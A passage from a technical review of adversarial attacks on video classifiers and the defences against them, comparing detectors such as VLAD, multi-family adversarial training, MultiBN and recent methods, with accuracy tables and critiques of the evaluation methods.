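where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For an invented case with two classes, let CLIP give 0.8 and 0.2. If the classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.04. If an attack changes that to 0.1 and 0.9, the score is about 1.25. VLAD flags a video when the score exceeds a threshold set on clean videos. A second version replaces p with certainty in the predicted class, because weaker attacks leave the classifier unsure and the scores too close together.

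They tested it on Kinetics-400 with three convolutional networks and the transformer MViT. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four models, using VLAD's second version. The shuffling detector compares the classifier's outputs before and after the frames are shuffled.

| Attack | AdvIT | Shuffling | VLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the full clip | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| FGSM on the full clip | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
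| One frame | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Flickering | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

AdvIT detects PGD well but does no better than guessing on the other attacks. Results for shuffling vary widely between networks, which the averages don't show. Against PGD, its AUC was 0.99 on MViT but 0.21 on SlowFast, where attacked videos kept their wrong label more reliably than clean videos kept their right one. Hwang and colleagues had found that shuffling almost completely neutralised an attack on SlowFast, but they limited the perturbation to 4 levels, while Mumcu and Yilmaz used about 8. Shuffling may therefore work only against the faintest perturbations.

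VLAD does not require the perturbation to be faint or to vary over time, so it has a better chance than the other detectors of catching borders and patches, but Mumcu and Yilmaz did not test it on either. Because CLIP receives the same attacked frames as the classifier, an attacker could compute one border that misleads both. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that an attack that also fools CLIP could succeed, but they did not test one.

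False alarms are also a practical problem. If one upload in 1,000 contains an attack and the threshold flags 5% of clean videos, a site would flag about 50 clean videos for every attacked one. The real number could be higher, because the test used only videos that the classifier had labelled correctly when clean, and CLIP would often disagree with the classifier's ordinary mistakes too.

### Defences and families

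In the table, percentages are accuracy with the defence in place, and decimals are AUC. A dash means that none of the tests described above covers that combination of defence and attack family. The figures don't show which defence is best, because the networks, datasets and budgets differ.

| Defence | Full clip | Few frames | Border | Patch | Flickering | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
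| Video compression (Armory) | 21% to 79% | 23% to 81% | 0% to 3% | 0% to 1% | 38% to 44% | Probably all of these |
| AdvIT | 0.45 to 0.92 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.35 | – |
| *PAT* | 0.94, mixed with few frames | 0.94, mixed with full clip | – | – | – | – |
| Rebuilding frames | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Temporal shuffling | Over 50% on three of four networks | 0.65 | – | – | 0.62 | – |
| Motion-based repair | 54.5% to 78.5% | 76.6% | – | – | 79.5% | 20.5% to 25.5% with BPDA |
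| SecVid | 79% to 100% | – | – | 72% to 89%, random noise | – | – |
| DiffPure, frame by frame | 54% to 71% | – | – | 65% to 72%, random noise | – | – |
| VLAD | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.91 | – | – | 0.88 | – |

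## Adversarial training against one family and against several

Adversarial training means training the classifier on attacked clips with their correct labels. This changes the classifier's weights, unlike the defences in the previous section, which clean or screen clips before an already trained classifier labels them. Adversarial training protects well against the attack used in training, but its protection against other families ranges from substantial to none.

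### The min-max objective

Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its usual form in work on still images. Let S be the set of perturbations that the mask and budget permit, and θ the weights of the classifier F. The aim is to

minimise E[ max L(F(X + δ), y) ],

where the maximum is over δ in S, the average E is over the training clips, and the minimum is over θ. The maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section of this reference, and the minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of clips, the procedure is as follows.

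1. Attack the current network, for example with five steps of PGD.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked clips, using their correct labels.
3. Change the weights to lower that loss.

The weights change after every batch, so the attack has to start again each time. With a five-step attack, one update takes six gradient computations instead of one.

The objective covers only the perturbations in S, so it gives no guarantee for perturbations outside S. If another family's permitted set lies inside S, its best attack cannot raise the loss more than the best attack from S can.

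### Training on one family at a time

Lo and Patel trained four copies of a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101, each against one of their four attacks, and tested every copy against all four. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Clean | PGD, full clip | Patch | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clips only | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| PGD, full clip | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 |
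| Patch | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
| Border | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Scattered pixels | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 |

Each attack does the least damage to the network trained on it. Lo and Patel put PGD and scattered pixels in one group and patches and borders in another, and training on an attack from one group rarely protects against attacks from the other. The highest accuracy across groups is 17.6%, for the patch-trained network against scattered pixels. The PGD-trained network's accuracy against borders is 0.6%, below the undefended network's 1.6%.

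The grouping works less well for patches and borders. Training on patches gave 54.0% against borders, but training on borders gave only 3.9% against patches.

### Why some protection carries over

Adversarial training does not guarantee protection against a family absent from training, because none of the four sets of permitted perturbations contains another. Protection sometimes carries over anyway, and the lack of containment does not explain where. The PGD-trained network kept 67.1% accuracy against scattered-pixel perturbations, which can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, although its training allowed changes of at most 4.

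The l2 size of the perturbations does not predict the pattern either. The border has by far the largest l2 bound of the four, but border training protected only against borders, not against the three smaller perturbations. The patch-trained network, however, resisted borders with an l2 bound twice that of the patches.

In *MultAV*, Lo and Patel measured how much the type of change matters when the region stays the same. They trained 3D ResNet-18 networks on attacks that either add to pixel values or multiply them, and tested both on multiplicative attacks. Against borders, training on additive attacks instead of multiplicative ones reduced accuracy from 66.4% to 51.2%. The loss was 5.4 points for faint noise over the full clip, 1.7 for patches and 0.8 for scattered pixels. A mismatch in region can reduce accuracy far more. On the larger network, accuracy against borders was 80.5% after border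 training and 0.6% after PGD training.

The position of the perturbation may explain why patch training protects against border attacks but border training does not protect against patches. Based on the geometry, Lo and Patel's randomly placed patch overlaps the 10-pixel border strip in about 42% of frames, so patch training includes some attacks on the edge, while border training includes none on the interior. This is an inference, and the overlap is small, with an average of only 9% of the patch's pixels falling inside the strip. Convolution may also help because it applies the same filters everywhere, so a network that learns to discount strong noise in one place may discount it in others.

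A network trained against border attacks can learn an easier solution, which is to ignore a fixed strip around the frame. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (Lo, Valanarasu and Patel, 2020) shows, for one video only, that a border-trained network's internal features are almost zero along the edge of the frame. The border-trained network's accuracies above, 80.5% under attack and 84.6% on clean clips, are also about what one would expect if it barely used the strip. A direct test would be to train on patches that stay at least 10 pixels from the edge and then attack with borders.

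### Normalisation statistics

Lo and Patel's own explanation is that attacks from different families produce different statistics inside the network. Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature z:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and offset. During training, μ and σ are computed from the current batch. During testing, they are normally averages collected during training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean clips and 4 on clips with a patch. Training on equal numbers of both gives an average of 2, which is wrong for both kinds of clip.

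To test the idea, Lo and Patel gave one network three sets of normalisation layers, called branches: one for clean clips, one for PGD and one for patches. All other weights were shared. They then sent each type of clip through each branch, computing the attack through the same branch.

| Branch | Clean | PGD, full clip | Patch | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7% | 21.3% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 23.8% |
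| PGD | 79.0% | 46.4% | 7.7% | 1.9% | 60.4% |
| Patch | 83.0% | 23.5% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 26.6% |

Switching branches raises accuracy against patches from 7.7% to 65.6%, although the convolution weights stay the same. This is strong evidence that the normalisation layers can provide much of the protection against a particular family. It is weaker evidence about the role of the statistics, because each branch also has its own γ and β, and Lo and Patel did not report the means or swap them alone. The experiment also had no border branch, so it cannot explain why border training fails against patches.

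### Average, maximum and multi-steepest-descent losses

An obvious remedy is to train on several families together. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways of doing this for images in 2019. With permitted sets S₁ to S_N, the average strategy adds up the losses from all N attacks:

minimise E[ Σᵢ max L(F(X + δᵢ), y) ], with δᵢ in Sᵢ.

For each clip, the maximum strategy trains only on the attack that raises the loss most. If PGD raises the loss to 1.5 and a patch raises it to 4.0, the average strategy uses both attacked clips, while the maximum strategy uses only the patched one. The trainer still has to compute both attacks to find out which is stronger.

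Maini, Wong and Kolter introduced multi-steepest descent (MSD) in 2020 to combine attack families limited by different norms, such as l2 and l∞. At each step, MSD tries one move from every family and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The next step starts from the result, so the final perturbation may contain moves from several families.

Lo and Patel also combined the average strategy with TRADES, which trains the network to give an attacked clip the same output as the clean one. All the methods trained on clean clips, PGD attacks and patch attacks. The test also included border and scattered-pixel attacks, which were not used in training.

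### MultiBN

MultiBN, Lo and Patel's own defence, keeps the three normalisation branches and adds a selector, a 3D ResNet-18 that classifies a clip as clean, PGD-like or patch-like. The selector turns its scores into three weights ρ that add up to 1, and each normalisation layer then outputs a mixture of its branches:

ẑ = ρ₁z₁ + ρ₂z₂ + ρ₃z₃.

For example, weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 with branch outputs of 1, 2 and 6 give 5.55, close to the preferred branch's 6. The mixture lets the gradient through, which a hard switch would not, so the selector and the classifier can train together. If the selector treats a border as patch-like, it gives most of the weight to the patch branch, which resists borders fairly well.

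When Lo and Patel chose the right branch by hand, the network scored 83.7% on clean clips and had a union accuracy of 40.7%. Using the automatic selector, and the joint training that goes with it, lowered these figures to 74.2% and 34.8%.

The branches add few parameters, but the selector is a whole network. Lo and colleagues count 33.0 million parameters in a 3D ResNet-18.

### Mean and union accuracy

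The table gives results in per cent for the 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101. The mean and union accuracies both cover the four attacks and the clean clips.

| Method | Clean | PGD | Patch | Border | Scattered | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Patch training only | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 47.1 | 7.9 |
| TRADES | 82.3 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
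| Average | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 45.3 | 17.3 |
| Maximum | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 38.3 | 5.5 |
| MSD | 70.2 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 56.0 | 34.6 | 0.7 |
| MultiBN | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 34.8 |

Training on patches alone gives slightly higher mean accuracy than the average strategy but less than half the union accuracy. Union accuracy is the more useful figure when an uploader can choose the attack for each clip.

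MultiBN has about twice the union accuracy of the average strategy, mainly because it resists border attacks better. Its failures also overlap, with many clips classified correctly under all four attacks and many others misclassified under several. Its union accuracy is 34.8%, but would be about 15% if the attacks succeeded independently of one another.

Clean accuracy fell by 14.8 points with MultiBN and 20.1 with the average strategy. It fell by only 6.7 points with TRADES, but TRADES gave almost no protection against patches and borders. A site that adopted MultiBN would mislabel 26% of unattacked clips instead of 11%.

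The average strategy gave higher union accuracy here than the maximum strategy, even though the maximum strategy trains on the worst attack for each clip. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the maximum strategy did better, with 33.7% union accuracy against 28.1% for the average strategy. MultiBN scored 36.9% there, so its lead is much smaller on images than on video.

None of the methods used borders in training, and their protection against this attack varied between networks. The average strategy's accuracy against borders was 18.5% on the ResNeXt but 3.5% on a 3D Wide ResNet-50. MultiBN scored 48.1% on the Wide ResNet, with a union accuracy of 37.8%. On HMDB51, its union accuracy was only 5.0%, compared with 1.4% for the average strategy.

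### How hard Lo and Patel attacked MultiBN

Kinfu and Vidal's criticism that these attacks are weak probably does not apply to the PGD step size. Related papers by Lo and Patel's group give the step size as 1 colour level for a limit of 4, which matches Kinfu and Vidal's rule. The small number of steps and the random patch positions may still have weakened the attacks.

Several checks support the results. Attacks with more steps or larger budgets lowered accuracy further, and unlimited perturbations reduced it to zero. Under attacks transferred from an undefended network, MultiBN had a union accuracy of 63.5%, so these attacks were much weaker than white-box ones. If MultiBN's robustness had come only from obscured gradients, the transferred attacks might have been stronger than the white-box ones.

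The selector is an obvious target, because a border that reaches the PGD branch leaves only 1.9% accuracy. Lo and Patel's adaptive attack maximises

L(label) + λ · L(selector),

where the second loss is large when the selector picks the wrong type. Accuracy rose as λ moved away from zero, so the extra term weakened the attack. This is less reassuring than it sounds. The ordinary white-box attack already sends gradients through the selector, and an attack with two aims may need more steps than an attack with one.

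An attacker could also put a border and faint noise on the same clip, a combination Lo and Patel did not test. Union accuracy does not cover this case, because it measures accuracy against attacks applied one at a time. The PGD branch is weak against borders, and the patch branch is only 23.5% accurate against PGD, so no branch suits such a clip.

### Adaptive, curriculum and generative training

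Kinfu and Vidal first varied the strength of a single family, full-clip PGD. Training on the strongest attack gave some of the worst results, although they had expected it to give the best. Training at ε = 8 with the step size that made the attack strongest reduced clean accuracy from 92.3% to 28.8%. Larger steps, which weakened the attack, gave higher accuracy on both clean and attacked clips.

Their adaptive method draws the budget at random for each batch and favours budgets that still cause a high loss. If Lᵢ is the total loss at budget i, its probability is

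P(i) = Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ.

Losses of 1, 2 and 5 give probabilities of 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. The method updates the probabilities every ten epochs and can choose between attack families in the same way. It takes less computation than the average strategy because most batches need only one attack.

Curriculum training replaces the random draw with a fixed order and raises ε from 0 to 12 as training proceeds. Generative training adds a second network, the generator, which is trained to remove the perturbation before classification. A third network learns to tell cleaned clips from real ones. The generator learns to bring its output close to the clean clip and to make the third network classify that output as real. In the full generative method, the generator and the classifier train together. A simpler version puts the generator in front of an ordinary classifier.

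The table gives accuracy on UCF101 under PGD with a tuned step size.

| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clips only | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| PGD, ε = 8, best step size | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| PGD, ε = 8, steps of 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Adaptive | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Curriculum, rising ε | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
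| Curriculum, falling ε | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Generator, ordinary classifier | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Generative, joint training | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 51.3% |

The order of the curriculum matters a great deal. Both versions use the same range of budgets ε, but the one that lowers ε ends on nearly clean clips, and the network may forget what it learned from the stronger attacks. Even when ε rose during training, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew with it, so the network was partly memorising attacked training clips.

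The two generative rows come from an easier test than the other rows, so their far better results are not directly comparable. Kinfu and Vidal state that the generator acts as a preprocessing step and was not attacked. The attacker computed the perturbation for the classifier alone, and the generator then altered it. A generator is a differentiable network, so a white-box attacker could compute gradients through it.

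### Scores above clean accuracy

Kinfu and Vidal then trained on four attack families: one-shot saliency, iterative saliency, patches and borders. They left out flickering to see whether the protection would extend to it. The table gives accuracy on 100 clips, averaged over three settings of each attack.

| Training | Clean | One-shot saliency | Iterative saliency | Patch | Border | Flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
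| Clean clips only | 93.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Adaptive | 92.6% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 67.5% | 80.2% | 53.1% |
| Generator, ordinary classifier | 92.7% | 74.0% | 76.6% | 63.1% | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| Generative, joint training | 79.3% | 85.1% | 86.3% | 81.9% | 86.6% | 58.1% |

All three methods improved accuracy by 56 to 87 points against the attack families used in training, but by only 11 to 16 points against flickering. With 100 clips, the gain against flickering is uncertain. As in Lo and Patel's cross-table, protection was much weaker against families not used in training.

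In the last row, the jointly trained model scored 79.3% on clean clips and between 81.9% and 86.6% on clips attacked with the four training families. This is a warning sign, because an attacker can always leave a clip unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack can never exceed clean accuracy. The attacks therefore turned some of the model's wrong predictions into correct ones. An attacker who chose whichever version of each clip fooled the model, original or attacked, would have held accuracy to 79.3% or less.

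The most likely reason is the untouched generator, which had learned to expect perturbed clips. Another possible reason is that the attack uses the true label to choose the direction of every step, so a network trained on the resulting noise may learn to infer the label from it. The experiment does not separate these causes.

The adaptive model's clean accuracy also needs explaining. It is 92.6% here, almost the same as the undefended network's, but 54.5% in the PGD experiment. As Lo and Patel found, training on patches and borders lowers clean accuracy less than training on PGD does. But their average strategy still reduced it by 20 points, even though it included clean clips. A test on all 3,783 clips, with union accuracy and attacks through the whole system, would show whether adaptive training avoids that loss.

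### OUDefend

Another approach is to make the network better suited to adversarial training. OUDefend, by Lo and colleagues, inserts a block into a 3D ResNet-18 to repair its internal features. One branch of the block shrinks the feature maps to gather context from a wide area, while the other enlarges them so that its filters capture fine detail. The block combines the output of both branches and adds only 0.6 million parameters.

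Adding OUDefend to adversarial training raised average accuracy across six attacks from 48.0% to 49.5%. About three quarters of that gain came from border attacks, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 81.8%. Against the other attacks, which included patches, scattered pixels and several kinds of full-clip noise, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

Each figure comes from a separate network trained on the same attack used to test it, so the experiment does not show whether OUDefend protects against several families. The clean accuracy of 77.9% comes from another network, trained only on clean clips, so it does not measure how much adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

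### Training against sparse attacks

Sparse attacks that limit the change to each pixel are a simpler case than border attacks. A full-clip perturbation with ε = 8 may leave some frames unchanged, so one that changes only three frames by at most 8 levels is also permitted. Training on full-clip PGD therefore covers these sparse attacks in principle, though a network trained against a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one.

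This argument does not apply to sparse attacks without a pixel limit. The l2,1 attack penalises the size of the perturbation but can still change a few pixels strongly. DeepSAVA, the one-frame attack by Mu and colleagues, also shifts pixels, and moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change a value by more than 100 levels. Mu and colleagues tested DeepSAVA only on networks without adversarial training, so its near-perfect fooling rate on I3D is not evidence about adversarially trained networks.

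Kinfu and Vidal's multi-attack experiment comes closest to training on sparse attacks, because it includes iterative saliency, which alters only as many frames as it needs. Their adaptive model scored 74.9% against iterative saliency, but it was also trained on three other attacks. A test of sparse training alone would have to vary which frames the attack changes. If the attack always changed the first frame, the network might learn to ignore that frame, much as border training seems to teach it to ignore the edge.

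### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) tests PGD-trained networks on nine attacks not used in training, including sparse ones. It also proposes a faster method, VFAT-WS, which separates the fine detail of each frame from the smooth parts and shifts the detail by several frames. This should make the network rely less on fine detail, where faint adversarial noise tends to lie. VFAT-WS adds a single PGD step and a loss that penalises different predictions for weakly and strongly altered versions of the same clip. Training a 3D ResNet-18 took 40 minutes with VFAT-WS, compared with 102 for ordinary PGD training.

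The table gives accuracy on UCF101 for that network and for Video Swin, a transformer. Both kinds of adversarial training used a limit of 8 levels.

| Network and training | Clean | l2,1 attack | Iterative saliency | Patch | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, clean clips only | 51.1% | 1.7% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| 3D ResNet-18, PGD | 42.5% | 29.6% | 35.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 34.2% | 37.8% | 39.2% | 39.1% |
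| Video Swin, clean clips only | 59.9% | 5.4% | 20.7% | 4.2% | 40.1% |
| Video Swin, PGD | 40.2% | 24.1% | 31.2% | 26.8% | 49.5% |
| Video Swin, VFAT-WS | 61.7% | 42.8% | 36.3% | 37.4% | 60.6% |

The PGD-trained ResNet's 35.4% accuracy under the border attack seems to contradict Lo and Patel's experiment, in which the network scored 0.6% even though it was much more accurate on clean clips. Training with a limit of 8 levels instead of 4 may have helped. But some of the attacks also look weaker here. Iterative saliency left the undefended ResNet with 12.5% accuracy, whereas the same kind of attack left Armory's network with 0%. The border attack left the undefended transformer with 40.1%.

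The PGD-trained transformer also scored higher with a border (49.5%) than on clean clips (40.2%). On HMDB51, the PGD-trained ResNet scored 15.7% on clean clips and 26.4% under PGD with a limit of 10 levels. As with generative training, such results mean the attacks were far from the worst case. The table is therefore better evidence that PGD training helps against sparse attacks, where theory and measurement agree, than that it protects against borders.

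Accuracy under faint noise also falls when the attack is stronger. With the noise limited to 16 levels, the PGD-trained ResNet kept 38.2% accuracy under PGD and 24.5% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. VFAT-WS did better under both, with 41.0% and 31.3%.

The 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues could make such results easier to compare because it runs every model and attack through the same software. So far, its ten defences all process the input, and none is adversarial training. Its 14 attacks do not include borders, patches or attacks on selected frames. Among the six defences with published results, the best raised accuracy under repeated FGSM from 5.2% to 14.0% by rotating the frames. Adversarially trained classifiers could do much better, but the benchmark would need more attack families to test whether their protection extends from one family to another.
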